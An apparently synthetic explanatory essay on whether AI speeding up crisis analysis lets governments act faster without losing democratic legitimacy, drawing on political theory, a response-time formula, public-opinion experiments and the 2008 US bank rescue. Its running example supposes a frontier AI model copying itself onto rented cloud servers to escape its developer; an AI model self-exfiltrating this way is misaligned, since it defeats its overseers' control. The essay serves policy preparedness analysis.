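# How far governments can rely on AI judgment in a crisis without losing democratic legitimacy

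## Why faster analysis may not mean a faster legitimate decision

In an emergency, a government has to find out what is happening, work out its options, decide, and act. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems can now read reports, compare options and draft plans in minutes or hours, where staff would need days or weeks. The whole decision may not speed up to match, because a democratic government also needs the right to carry out its plan, and the steps that give it that right require people to read, argue, vote and object. One argument holds that these steps limit how fast a government can legitimately act, and that no improvement in AI can remove that limit.

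In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) ask officials to imagine that an unreleased frontier model (one of the most capable AI systems) copies itself onto rented cloud computers. Suppose the developer alerts the government, and within an hour a separate AI system that officials have good reason to trust locates the likely copies and draws up a sound plan to order three cloud companies to switch off certain data centres for four days. The plan would also take down hospital booking systems, payrolls and several thousand innocent businesses. No legislator or affected business knows about it. Mengesha and colleagues list what a government would have to settle: who detects the escape, which agency is responsible, whom it should consult, and what legal powers it needs to stop the model. The AI system's plan does not answer most of these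 questions. The government can act on the plan immediately, or it can take time to answer them while the model continues to copy itself.

### What a legitimate decision needs

Legitimacy gives a government's decision a rightful claim to be obeyed. Being correct is neither necessary nor sufficient for a decision to be legitimate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) separates this normative sense from a descriptive one, associated with the sociologist Max Weber, in which a regime is legitimate when people believe in its authority. Surveys can measure this second sense, perceived legitimacy, but a frightened public might applaud a shutdown that no law permits. Philosophers disagree about how far good results contribute to normative legitimacy, but few think good results are enough. *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (Engin, Gordon and colleagues, 2026)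 uses "authoritarian efficiency" for a state that is able to act but lacks legitimacy, and "institutional impotence" for legitimacy without the ability to act.

The argument about speed depends on three requirements. One is consent, which here means that the public or its elected representatives authorise a particular measure, the four-day shutdown. Philosophers since the seventeenth century have mostly used the word for people's agreement to have a government at all. A legislature might authorise the measure years in advance, through a law that lets a minister switch off data centres once a stated condition is met. It might also vote on the day, or confirm the order afterwards, perhaps with a sunset clause, which ends an emergency power on a fixed date unless the legislature renews it.

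Accountability means that an identifiable person or body must explain a decision and can face consequences for it. This definition follows Bovens (2007), who describes in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a parliament, a court or an audit office. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, and the forum can ask questions and pass judgement. Bovens includes the possibility of consequences because without it an official is only providing information. He also treats accountability as retrospective, so the inquiry into the shutdown can wait until next month. But somebody must actually make the decision during the crisis, and understand it well enough to defend it at the inquiry.

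The third requirement is contestation, which means that people affected by a decision need effective means to challenge it and have it changed. *Two-dimensional Democracy and the International Domain* (Pettit, 2002) compares the people in a democracy to authors, who shape policy through elections, and to editors, who can challenge a decision with some prospect of seeing it amended or rejected. An editor influences even the articles that go through untouched, because the writer knows the editor could have stopped them. Citizens who could have objected to a decision have the same kind of influence, even if they chose not to object. But that influence depends on a real chance to step in, which a cloud customer does not have if they learn of the shutdown only when their service stops.

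How much AI disrupts all this depends on the level of reliance, meaning how much of the decision rests on AI. At the lowest level, the system supplies information, such as a map of where the copies probably are, and officials devise the response. At the middle level, it recommends an action and a human approves it. At the highest level, it acts without approval. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) sets out the terms specialists use for the human role. A person "in the loop" approves each decision, which is the middle level. A person "on the loop" monitors the system and intervenes on exceptions, while one "over the loop" sets objectives and reviews overall performance. Both of these roles fit the highest level, because the system acts in individual cases without approval.

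The middle level can become the highest in practice without any change in the rules. A minister who receives a forty-page plan at 10.55 and must sign by 11.00 is only formally in the loop. This is nominal approval, meaning human sign-off with too little time, information or freedom to refuse for it to be a real decision. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* lists several conditions for real oversight, including that overseers know they may override the system, have training that includes cases where it was wrong, can override it without damaging their careers, and can see its confidence and limits when they decide. Engin and colleagues likewise reject the assumption that having a human formally present is enough for accountability.

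### Where the time goes

Response time runs from the first usable warning to the moment a measure takes effect, and it has four parts. Detection (D) is the time a government needs to recognise that the warning is real. Analysis (A) is the time it needs to work out what is happening and draft a response. Authorisation and challenge (L) is the time in which those with the right to decide do so and others can object. Execution (E) is the time needed to put the measure into effect.

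Engineers have long divided work between people and machines in a similar way. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, list four functions that a machine can take over, each to any degree from fully manual to fully automatic: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and implementing the action. Three of these closely match detection, analysis and execution. Selecting a decision matches authorisation less closely, because a machine can select an option that nobody has authorised.

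If the four parts follow one another, and AI speeds up analysis by a factor k, the response time is

T = D + A/k + L + E

Take a crisis in which detection needs 2 days, analysis 10, authorisation and challenge 6, and execution 2.

| Speed-up of analysis (k) | Response time (days) | Share spent on authorisation and challenge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no AI) | 20 | 30% |
| 10 | 11 | 55% |
| 100 | 10.1 | 59% |
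| without limit | approaches 10 | approaches 60% |

Analysis takes half of the original 20 days, so making it ten times as fast cuts the total only to 11 days. Another tenfold improvement saves less than a day, and no further speed-up in analysis can bring the total below ten. This is an example of Amdahl's law, which computer scientists formulated for machines with many processors. If only a share p of a job can go faster, the overall speed-up never exceeds 1/(1 − p), which here is a factor of two. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies the same law to AI-assisted work in general. In its model, adding AI agents does not speed up the part of the work that is new enough to need human thought. If the model is right, k, the factor by which AI speeds up analysis, should be smaller in a crisis that nobody has seen before.

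The measured values of k come from governments describing their own tools, not from real emergencies. *AI for a Planet Under Pressure* (2025) found that AI was still little used openly in decisions about interconnected shocks. The nearest thing to a crisis test is DASH 3, a simulated combat exercise that the US Air Force ran in 2025 with Canadian and British operators. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports that AI tools produced plans in under a minute, while people typically took about 19 minutes. The official summary was "up to 90% faster", which is a tenfold speedup (k = 10) if it means a 90% cut in time. The best tools produced viable plans 97% of the time, against 48% for people, but this compares the best tools with typical people. Humans made the final decision, and Henley does not report how long that took.

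The British tool Consult is a civilian example. It sorted over 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry into themes in about two hours, according to the UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers' money and delivers greater government efficiency*. Experts then needed 22 hours to check the results. The older method took months, according to an official description, *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking*, so the gain is large. But human checking now takes most of the time, and doubling the tool's speed would save only about one hour in 24. Even within analysis, the effective k therefore depends on how much checking officials require.

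In practice steps overlap, although the formula adds them up as if each waited for the one before. Only steps on the critical path, the longest chain of steps that have to wait for each other, add to the total. Suppose that four of the six days of authorisation are briefings and hearings that can start as soon as analysis does, and only the last two, for debate and a vote, need the finished plan. The response then takes 16 days without AI, since the hearings fit inside the ten days of analysis, and ten days with it. The total reaches ten days when k is 2.5, because analysis and hearings then both take four days. Speeding up analysis further doesn't shorten the response, because the debate still has to wait for the hearings to finish.

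AI might also shorten detection and execution, though execution may be hard to speed up. In a small pilot that rated 13 of 65 government capabilities, Mengesha and colleagues judged that most could not be ready within a scenario's timescale without earlier preparation. Even if AI cut both stages to almost nothing, the six days of authorisation and challenge in the original example would remain.

### Shorter warnings and the floor argument

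A minimum of ten days hardly matters when the harm is a year away, but governments may get less notice than that. In Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that AI able to do the work of human researchers would probably drive a century of technological progress in under a decade. Governments would face new weapons, attempts to seize power and other choices that are hard to reverse, on a timescale "far shorter than what human institutions are designed for". If the last century had run ten times as fast, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, believed that even a 24-hour deadline would have led to a different and far riskier course. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect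 AI advisers to help, perhaps a great deal, but they think the speed of human brains and the schedules of institutions would still hold good decisions back.

They put no figure on warning times, but their tenfold acceleration gives a rough idea if warnings shrink along with everything else. A threat that would once have given two years' notice would give about ten weeks. Six months would become 18 days, which is enough for the 11-day response in the example but not the 20-day one, so the government would respond in time only with AI. Three months would become nine days, and even instant analysis would then come too late unless the government shortened another step, most obviously authorisation. Forethought's *Project Ideas* (2024) considers technological growth at 30 times the present rate, which would cut even two years' notice to 24 days. Time pressure can also make people careless, which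 *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) lists among the ways faster AI progress could weaken human oversight.

Nothing in the formula fixes authorisation and challenge at six days, or at any other number. The claim that they have a minimum is a separate one, and it rests on premises about people and about democracy:

1. A government's decision in a crisis is legitimate only if it leaves enough room for consent, accountability and contestation.
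2. All three require people to do something. Representatives have to understand a measure in order to authorise it, an official has to grasp it well enough to answer for it, and those affected have to learn of it and reach someone with the power to change it.
3. These activities take a minimum of human time, which faster analysis does not remove.
4. At least some of them have to take place before the measure takes effect.
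5. Therefore there is a shortest response time below which the decision loses legitimacy, however fast the analysis is.

That shortest time, the legitimacy floor, is D + M + E, where M is the least time that authorisation and challenge can take. It is the response time that would remain if analysis took no time. A government that responds faster than this may still choose the right measure and save lives, but on this argument its claim to obedience is weaker.

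Premises 3 and 4 connect legitimacy to time, and political theorists disagree about both. Premise 3 would fail if AI could deliberate on citizens' behalf. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) raises this possibility but leaves open how such agents could remain legitimate at speeds that rule out real-time human oversight. The more of the work a legislature can do years before the warning, or a court can do months after it, the weaker premise 4 becomes.

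## The dispute over whether democracy needs a minimum time

The idea that a legitimate decision takes time is much older than AI. Political theorists first applied it to parliaments and presidents, and two of its recent defenders had fast markets and the euro crisis in mind. Some of their arguments directly support a minimum time for legitimate decisions, while others support related rules about who may hold power or whether a decision can be undone.

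### Slow legislatures and fast executives

Liberal theorists since Montesquieu have expected the branches of government to work at different speeds. A legislature brings together many people who disagree, and its claim to make law rests on their having debated each proposal thoroughly, whereas an executive exists to act. Alexander Hamilton made both points in Federalist No. 70, an essay defending the US Constitution. He wrote that in a legislature "promptitude of decision is oftener an evil than a benefit", while a single executive supplies "decision, activity, secrecy, and dispatch".

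In *Constitutionalism in an Age of Speed* (2002), the political scientist William Scheuerman describes the traditional view that a legislature earns its privileged place only if it takes its time. A parliament that rushes a measure through can keep pace with events, but it risks giving up the deliberation that made its approval worth having. The executive cannot make up for this loss, because one voice cannot represent the range of views that a large assembly can. Scheuerman predicts that power will drift towards executives if they are the branch best equipped for rapid action and economic and social life increasingly rewards it. He concedes that only systematic empirical research could show whether this is happening. He also points out that ambitious leaders have a reason to exaggerate or even manufacture crises, since their advantage in speed counts most in a crisis. His later chapter,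 *Time and the Separation of Powers* (2024), extends the worry to the whole division of power between branches, which he compares to clockwork that social acceleration can upset.

AI could widen the gap in speed between the executive and the legislature. A president's staff can use a model to work on a plan as soon as a warning arrives, while several hundred legislators still have to read the plan and debate it. Much depends on who has the tools, since a legislature with its own AI analysts could at least start asking good questions sooner.

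In *Politicizing Europe*, the political theorist Jonathan White (2014) considers how speed affects people who want to object to a decision. Opponents can normally prepare because they know from election dates and parliamentary timetables when a decision is coming. They lost that notice from 2010, when European leaders improvised rescue funds and aid packages for countries in the euro crisis. White describes four disadvantages for opponents. First, leaders choose the moment, so opponents can only react. Second, leaders set the pace, and opponents who hurry to keep up may sacrifice the careful scrutiny that made them worth hearing. Third, outsiders struggle to tell who made a decision or whether it is temporary, and so whether to fight it. Fourth, opposition starts to look like an obstacle to effective government. Only the second is strictly about how much time opponents have. A government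 could remedy much of the third without slowing down, by naming the responsible minister and printing an expiry date on the order.

White also ties legitimacy to the expectation that politics will continue. *The Future as a Democratic Resource* (2025) argues that fallible procedures and deep disagreements do not fatally weaken a democracy so long as people see it as a continuing process. The losing side then has a reason to comply, because the matter can come up again. *In praise of sluggish politics* (Eagleton, 2024), a review of White's book *In the Long Run*, argues that some victories should be final. Eagleton's examples are the abolition of 12-hour working days for children, which nobody should want to reopen, and a shift to a sustainable economy, which should be both quick and irreversible. This is a fair objection to treating every decision as provisional, but a weaker one to keeping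 hasty decisions reversible to limit the damage from mistakes.

Philip Pettit instead grounds legitimacy in popular control of the state. In *The Control Theory of Legitimacy*, he considers theories that base a state's legitimacy on the benefits it brings, on its merits, or on the relation between its will and the will of its people. He prefers the last kind because he thinks that only popular control protects people from domination. By his definition, someone dominates you if they can interfere with you arbitrarily, even if they never do, so even a kind master dominates his slaves. Pettit argues in *On the People's Terms* that state coercion avoids domination to the extent that citizens share control over those in power equally.

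Pettit's test supports a minimum time less directly than Scheuerman's argument does, because it concerns a standing power rather than the speed of each decision. A fire chief who can order an evacuation on the spot does not dominate anyone if the law limits the order, a court will hear complaints and the council can dismiss the chief. On this view, a fast decision becomes a problem when it is not subject to those checks, for instance because its effects are complete before any of them can operate.

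### Who can answer for a decision made by AI

Unlike these theories, the argument made by Engin and colleagues is about machines. They hold that a government may not hand a "non-delegable core" of decisions to an algorithm, however capable it becomes. The core covers decisions that determine fundamental rights, use coercive power, have irreversible consequences, or call for moral judgement in circumstances that nobody could fully specify in advance. The order to switch off data centres in the earlier example would fall within it, since it coerces three companies and some of its effects on hospitals may be permanent.

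In the 1970s, the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum argued that computers should never make certain decisions because they lack compassion and wisdom. That argument weakens if machines come to display something like either quality. Engin and colleagues base their case for limits on who can answer for a decision, and leave open whether AI judgement is better or worse than human judgement. Authority in a parliamentary democracy runs from voters to parliament to ministers to officials, and the people at each link can be questioned, overruled or removed. An AI system can log its outputs and pass an audit, but it cannot bear responsibility, so if the chain ends in one, nobody at that end can answer for what happened.

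On this account, better AI makes the problem harder, because humans are less able to second-guess a system that is right more often. An official who always defers to it has in effect delegated the decision. Engin and colleagues cite Australia's Robodebt scheme, in which the government progressively removed human review from automated debt notices. Hundreds of thousands of debts turned out to be unlawful, and it took a Royal Commission to establish who was accountable.

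Engin and colleagues consider three ways around the requirement. Humans could write the rules that the AI applies, a second AI could check the first, or the government could argue that algorithms are often more consistent and easier to inspect than the bureaucracies they replace. Engin and colleagues accept that consistency and ease of inspection are real gains, but argue that these improve what the system does without settling who is responsible for it. They object to the second AI for the same reason, since it adds another step without making a person responsible.

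Their answer about human-written rules is weaker. They say such rules cannot cover core decisions because, by definition, no one can specify those decisions adequately beforehand. This is true of unforeseen moral judgement, the last item on their list. But a decision can be coercive and irreversible and still be easy to specify. For example, a rule could require flooding certain fields if the river passes a set mark, to save the town downstream. A legislature could debate that rule for a year and take full responsibility for it.

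The non-delegable core also implies little about how long a decision must take. It requires a person to take part in the decision itself, which a well-briefed official might do in minutes. If legitimacy takes days, most of that time must be needed for consent and contestation.

Another argument about AI concerns whether governments can give reasons for their decisions. When a public body decides against someone, it ought to show them how the decision connects to the law and the facts of the case. According to *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026), the philosopher Thomas Christiano grounds democratic authority in the related idea that institutions must treat people as equals in ways those people can recognise. Many machine-learning systems recommend an action because a case statistically resembles earlier ones, and even specialists cannot fully explain how these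 systems reach a result. A language model can write out reasons for a plan, but those reasons may not describe how it produced the plan.

How much a faster decision weakens democratic legitimacy depends on what the AI replaces. Suppose a model ranks hospitals for emergency generators and an official then justifies the ranking from the evidence. The public still gets reasons it can examine and dispute. But the government has to wait while the official works through the justification, so requiring reasons puts some human time back into the response even when the analysis was instant.

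### Someone has to act first

An emergency can require action before a legislature can meet. John Locke made this point in the *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), where he defended prerogative, the power to act for the public good without a law and sometimes against one. He argued that a legislature is not always sitting and is usually too numerous and too slow. In his example, the law protects an innocent man's house, but someone must be free to pull it down to stop a fire spreading from next door.

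The German jurist Carl Schmitt, who advised the Weimar government in its final crisis, went much further. In Scheuerman's account, Schmitt thought that in a divided society only an executive with mass backing could carry out major constitutional reform, with a mandate from the people's answer to a question that only the authorities could ask. Schmitt hoped that this would help to dismantle liberal democracy. The American law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule, who do not share that aim, argue in *The Executive Unbound* (2011) that law does little to restrain a modern executive, and that politics and public opinion restrain it instead. White finds the interest in political restraints promising but thinks it complacent to believe that appeals to public opinion, backed by media commentary, already restrain the executive enough.

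Locke's example of the fire is hard to answer if premise 4 of the floor argument applies to every measure. That premise requires some of the human steps to come before a measure takes effect, but clearly someone may pull down a house to stop a fire before a court has met. Whoever acts first can still be held to account afterwards. Locke allowed prerogative only for the public good, and thought that a people could resist a ruler who abused it. *Constitutionalizing the EU in an age of emergencies* (2022) likewise considers what people can achieve by contesting a decision after the event, though only as an interim solution until the EU reforms its constitution.

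Later review can help only if the decision's effects can still be changed. If a court examines the four-day shutdown after one day, it can still order the data centres switched back on and spare innocent businesses three days of losses. But that ruling would come too late for a patient who missed urgent treatment on the first day, just as any later ruling would for the owner of Locke's demolished house. They may receive compensation and an apology, but they never had the chance to get the decision changed, which is what contestation means.

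Premise 4 therefore holds only for the irreversible part of a measure, so M in the floor, D + M + E, should count only the steps that must come before the measure. In the earlier example, the floor is ten days if all six days of authorisation and challenge must come first, but five days if five of those six can safely follow the measure. A government can lower the floor by choosing a measure that it can undo, such as a shutdown that lapses after 24 hours unless the legislature extends it.

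This carries a risk, which follows from Scheuerman and White's observations about power. An executive that acts first also describes the emergency first, and opponents have to argue against something already in place. Reversible measures tend to be reversible on paper, but only a record of real cases can show whether anyone reverses them.

### A slow failure also costs legitimacy

Suppose a government spends six days on hearings while a flood destroys a town. It has followed the procedures for obtaining consent but failed to protect the people who gave it. If good results contribute to legitimacy, as some philosophers think, then delay can reduce a government's legitimacy as well as increase it.

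Sætra (2020), in *A shallow defence of a technocracy of artificial intelligence*, uses the appeal to results to argue for AI government. Sætra argues that a government ought to carry out whichever policies best serve its society's fundamental values, and that if AI becomes better than people at finding those policies, the government should let it find them. The paper assumes that AI has this ability, explores the assumption through a thought experiment about a "magical decision box", and does not assume at the outset that democracy is the ultimate goal. It then examines five objections: that people need political activity to thrive, that legitimacy needs participation, that machines should not decide matters affecting human lives, that such a system would lack transparency, and that it would lack accountability. Sætra concludes that none of them defeats the proposal, provided that humans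 choose society's direction and basic goals and keep mechanisms for control and backup.

One reply is that knowing better does not by itself give anyone the right to rule. Rost cites the philosopher David Estlund, who calls the contrary assumption the "expert/boss fallacy". A doctor who knows which operation you need must still get your consent. Rost also discusses Joseph Raz's service conception of authority, which is more favorable to experts. For Raz, an authority is legitimate if following its directives helps people do what they already have reason to do. They need not understand its reasoning if they can independently assess its track record, which would take much less time than deliberating over every directive. But Rost doubts that people could make that assessment if the AI were far more capable than they are. Crises make it harder still because they are rare, so an AI system that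 has advised on two escaped models has too short a record to assess, unlike one that has advised on ten thousand tax appeals.

It is also harder than it sounds to have people set the goals and AI choose only the means. Everyone in the data-centre example wants to contain the model and keep hospitals running. They disagree about how much hospital disruption to accept for a given degree of containment, and no election has settled that. Sætra grants that technical questions are political too. If an AI system decides how much of one goal to give up for another, it is making some of the decisions that Sætra reserves for people.

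Even so, the objection about results partly succeeds. It shows that waiting can be worse than deciding quickly, though not that a rushed decision has all the legitimacy of a deliberate one. Engin and colleagues insist on human responsibility, but they accept that a state fails the public if it declines to use a system that would materially improve outcomes. A government that decides in less than the minimum time then needs to justify its speed, and the harm that waiting would have caused can be a justification.

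### Thinking in advance

In *Thinking in an Emergency* (2011), the literary scholar Elaine Scarry rejects the belief that emergencies leave no time for thought. People who learn CPR think through what to do long before anyone's heart stops, and practise until they can act within seconds. Scarry thinks governments can prepare in a similar way. If she is right, speed and deliberation conflict only when a government has not deliberated early enough.

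In *Agency, Design and 'Slow Democracy'*, Saward (2015) argues more broadly that democratic time is something people design. He criticises Scheuerman and others for treating one familiar set of institutions as democracy itself, and for overlooking what states and politicians can do about tempo. Speed and loss of control do not always go together. Governments have found slow developments such as ageing populations and global warming very hard to deal with, yet they can regulate some fast-moving investment within their borders. Politicians also manage appearances, as when a mayor promises immediate action in public but consults widely behind the scenes.

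Saward wants to protect slowness. He suggests devices such as committees that are shielded from outside pressure while they examine bills, formal pauses for public comment or pilot projects, and referendums in several stages. But if a constitution can require a pause, it can also set when the pause happens. A country could hold its hearings and public consultation on emergency shutdowns in a quiet year, then leave a short check for the day of the emergency. In the formula, this moves part of M to before the warning arrives, so that part adds nothing to the response time.

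European officials have faced calls for an "emergency script", a set of extra powers that would switch on in exceptional situations. White opposes this in *Constitutionalising the EU in an age of emergencies*, arguing that such arrangements assume short emergencies. The Roman republic could appoint a dictator for a war because the campaigning season was limited. Today's emergencies often grow out of long-running political, economic and climate problems, so they have no natural end. Leaders who know they can fall back on extra powers also have less reason to tackle those problems early. White would prefer permanent institutions that can cope with extremes, with a simpler European executive under a stronger parliament, and writes that the key principle in extreme circumstances "should not be speed but consent", partly because, White argues, consent makes people more likely to comply.

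These criticisms apply much more strongly to open-ended powers than to narrow ones. A law that lets a minister take all necessary measures in a digital emergency invites the abuses White fears. There is less room for abuse if the law permits only one action for 24 hours, once two agencies have confirmed a stated condition. But narrow rules cover only what their drafters foresaw, and an escaped model might copy itself somewhere the law never mentions. Someone would also have to decide whether the condition had been met, and under pressure that judgement could be the hardest part of the response.

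Thinking ahead can greatly shorten the time needed to authorise a response to a familiar kind of crisis. It saves much less time in an unfamiliar one, and AI-accelerated technology is likely to produce unfamiliar crises.

### Faster deliberation with AI

AI might also undermine premise 3, that the human steps take a minimum of time, by making the deliberation itself faster.

A legislature needs some of its time because members speak in turn. If a hundred members each speak for five minutes, the debate lasts more than eight hours, however quickly they think. Software can let people contribute at the same time. On the platform Polis, participants write short statements and vote on one another's, and an algorithm uses the votes to find statements that win support from participants who otherwise disagree. *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* (Revel and Pénigaud, 2025) explains how language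 models change this process. A model can question a participant about a view, read thousands of free-form answers and draft a summary of where the group agrees and where it is divided. In some designs the model also predicts how each person would rate several drafts, and the system uses those predictions to choose one.

In the best-known experiment of this kind, Tessler and colleagues (2024) had small groups in Britain discuss divisive issues such as Brexit and immigration, while an AI mediator called the "Habermas Machine" drafted statements of common ground from what participants wrote. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators, and the groups ended up less divided. This is good evidence that AI can speed up the search for a compromise without making the compromise worse. However, the participants were not governing anyone and did not have to live under what they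 agreed.

Revel and Pénigaud distinguish representing what a public thinks from deciding on its behalf. In their view, a public has no single collective will that a better instrument could measure. Its views can only be represented more or less reasonably, and each representation depends on design choices such as whom to sample and what counts as common ground. They would use AI summaries as a compass that shows possible directions, but they call it dangerously misguided to let the summaries determine binding decisions. A second concern is that people should have the chance to reflect. Reading other people's arguments may change someone's mind, and a vote predicted from what they said beforehand could miss the change. Even an accurate prediction authorises nothing, because it is not a vote.

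At 250 words a minute, a legislator needs just over an hour to read a forty-page emergency plan of 16,000 words, and two minutes to read a 500-word summary. Reading only the summary saves about an hour but requires trusting whoever wrote it. If an AI system wrote both the plan and the summary, the legislator finishes sooner but also relies more on AI. The opposition could restore some balance by using a separate model to summarize the plan's weaknesses, which would add two minutes of reading.

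AI can therefore reduce M, perhaps by a lot where most of the delay comes from collecting views, scheduling speakers and drafting amendments. It cannot reduce M to zero, because a person still has to understand enough to say yes or no. Nobody in this debate has measured how long that takes for a decision of national importance.

### What people report when governments use AI

Where theorists disagree about what legitimacy requires, one option is to ask the public. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, tested how people in the United Kingdom react when government tasks move from officials to AI. They recruited participants through the online panel Prolific, with quotas for sex, age and political affiliation, and analysed answers from 1,198 of them. Each participant read a randomly chosen version of each of three short scenarios, on tax, welfare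 benefits and bail, and had to stay on each page for at least 30 seconds. One version described officials doing the work as they do now, another described AI taking over with clear benefits, and the others kept those benefits but added a paragraph about one risk.

| Version of the scenario | Feeling of lost control (1 to 7) | Trust in government |
|---|---|---|
| Officials do the work | 4.14 | 3.21 |
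| AI, benefits only | about 4.5 | 3.71 |
| AI, with risk that the state comes to depend on it | 5.43 | below 3.21 |
| AI, with risk that people cannot challenge it | 5.36 | below 3.21 |
| AI, with risk that nobody can see how it decides | 5.43 | below 3.21 |

Even the favourable description, which raised people's trust, made them feel less in control. When people read about a risk alongside the benefits, trust fell below its starting point, and between 65.6% and 70.5% wanted the state to use less AI. Wuttke and colleagues call this pattern "failure by success". Early gains in efficiency encourage governments to use more AI, and wider use makes the public more aware of what it has given up.

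The rise in trust may partly reflect how the researchers measured it. One of their two statements was that the government makes "quick and good decisions", and people who had just read that AI makes government more efficient might well agree with that without trusting the government more in any deeper sense. The scenarios also involved routine tasks, not emergencies, and the researchers did not vary how long the government took, so the experiment cannot show whether people would accept a loss of control in exchange for a faster rescue.

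A better experiment could fill those gaps but would not settle the normative question. The AI in the second row of the table could be the same system as the one in the fourth, with the same lack of an effective appeal. People who have not heard about the missing appeal trust the government more. If their trust made the decision legitimate, a government could make its decisions more legitimate by hiding their faults. People may also distrust a system that has a good appeal procedure because they have never heard of the procedure.

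Perceived legitimacy also matters because people who feel that they have lost control may ignore an evacuation order, which would make a fast decision slow to carry out. Surveys can help to test White's claim that consent improves compliance, because it is a claim about behaviour. They can also show which safeguards people care about. In this survey, people were about as troubled by the lack of any way to challenge a decision as by dependence on AI or its opacity.

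### What is left of the floor argument

Premise 2, that consent, accountability and contestation require people to do something, holds up best. Faster tools change how people authorise, answer for and challenge decisions, but a predicted vote or a second AI system cannot do these things for them. Premise 1, that a legitimate crisis decision leaves room for all three, holds only in a weaker form. Leaving too little room reduces a government's claim to obedience, but the harm of waiting may still justify acting.

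Premises 3 and 4 depend on facts. Some minimum of human time surely exists, but it might be twenty minutes or two weeks, and no theory of legitimacy can determine which. Nor can theory establish how much of the delay in a real crisis came from people weighing a decision and how much came from late warnings, missing data or indecisive leaders. Premise 4 holds for irreversible effects that no earlier decision had authorised. For all other effects, it depends on whether later checks work in practice, meaning that legislatures really amend emergency measures, courts stop them, and the people affected get back what they lost.

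## The 2008 US bank rescue: two weeks to obtain consent

The 2008 US bank rescue is one example of how long it takes a government in a hurry to obtain consent. That September, the Treasury asked Congress for $700 billion to stabilise the banking system. President Bush, the leaders of both parties in the House of Representatives and both presidential candidates came to support the request. Congress took thirteen days to pass it, without help from AI.

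The crisis became acute on 15 September, when the investment bank Lehman Brothers went bankrupt. Investors rushed to withdraw their cash from money market funds, which make short-term loans to companies. Savers had treated these funds as almost as safe as a bank account. Companies rang the Treasury, worried they would not be able to pay their staff.

By then the Treasury had already done much of its analysis. Swagel (2009), an economist and then an assistant secretary there, describes a "break-the-glass" memo that he and a colleague wrote after another investment bank, Bear Stearns, collapsed in March. The memo, which went through more than a dozen versions in March and April, set out four ways to rescue the banks. The government could buy their bad assets, insure those assets, buy stakes in the banks, or refinance risky mortgages with a government guarantee. Every option needed an act of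 Congress, and Swagel saw no prospect of one while the economy was still growing. He thought Congress would agree only if Henry Paulson, the Treasury secretary, and Ben Bernanke, the chair of the Federal Reserve (the US central bank), announced that the financial system was close to collapse, and by then it might be too late.

On 17 September Paulson told staff that Congress must explicitly endorse any large rescue. He would neither ask the Federal Reserve to take it on nor look for a loophole in an existing law. Most of the dates below come from Swagel. The count for the first House vote is from the Congressional Record, and the count for the last is from ProPublica's *House Vote 681*.

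| Date in 2008 | Event |
|---|---|
| 16 September | Federal Reserve lends to the failing insurer AIG |
| 17 September | Paulson decides to seek approval from Congress |
| 18 September | Paulson and Bernanke brief congressional leaders in the evening |
| 20 September | Treasury sends Congress a three-page proposal |
| 23–24 September | Paulson and Bernanke testify in public |
| 29 September | House rejects an expanded bill, 228 to 205 |
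| 1 October | Senate passes a revised bill, 74 to 25 |
| 3 October | House passes it, 263 to 171, and President Bush signs it |
| 13 October | Nine largest banks agree to sell shares to the government |
| 28 October | Treasury pays out the first money |

The S&P 500 share index fell almost 9% on the day of the rejection. That fall is a poor measure of the harm caused by delay, because the Dow Jones index recovered much of its own loss the next day, as Posner and Vermeule note in *Crisis Governance in the Administrative State*. The Dow then lost 18% in the week after the law passed. Investors evidently wanted the bill, but its passage did not calm them. Swagel suspects that the campaign for consent itself did some damage, because Paulson and Bernanke had to tell the public how bad things were, and households and firms then cut their spending.

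Congress had already dropped some of its usual procedures to move this fast. On 28 September the House took up a resolution to waive the two-thirds vote it normally needs to consider a Rules Committee report on the day it appears (*Waiving Requirement of Clause 6(a) of Rule XIII*, Congressional Record, 2008). In their summary, *Providing for the consideration of the Senate amendment to H.R. 3997* (2008), the minority Republicans on the House Rules Committee complained of a "closed rule" that also denied members a motion to send the bill back to committee. Ordinary members could accept or refuse the leaders' text but not amend it.

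### What Congress added

The US Treasury's *Legislative Proposal for Treasury Authority to Purchase Mortgage-Related Assets* (2008) would have given the secretary almost complete freedom. Its most contentious clause stated that the secretary's decisions "may not be reviewed by any court of law or any administrative agency". Swagel calls the draft a starting point for negotiation and its brevity a communication mistake. The *Emergency Economic Stabilization Act of 2008* kept the $700 billion but changed most of the conditions.

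| | Proposal of 20 September | Law of 3 October |
|---|---|---|
| Release of money | $700 billion at once | $250 billion, then $100 billion if the president certifies a need, then $350 billion unless Congress blocks it within 15 days |
| What the Treasury may buy | Mortgage-related assets | Also any other financial instrument it considers necessary, after consulting the Federal Reserve's chair and notifying Congress |
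| Review by courts | None | Limited |
| Reports to Congress | Within three months, then twice a year | Within 60 days, then every 30 days, and after each $50 billion committed |
| Publication of prices | Not required | Within two business days |
| New overseers | None | An oversight board, a congressional panel and a special inspector general |
| Public share in later gains | Not required | Rights to buy shares in firms that sell assets |
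| Executive pay | No limits | Some limits |

Most of these changes improved accountability, because officials now had to explain their purchases to several bodies while the programme was running. The staged release also gave Congress a second chance to decide, though a weak one. The last $350 billion would become available after 15 days unless Congress passed a resolution to block it, which the president could veto.

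The end date was also weaker than it looked. According to Ropes & Gray's *Economic Stabilization Act Provisions You May Have Missed* (2008), the power to buy assets was due to end on 31 December 2009, but the Treasury could extend it to October 2010. A full sunset clause would have left Congress to decide whether to extend it.

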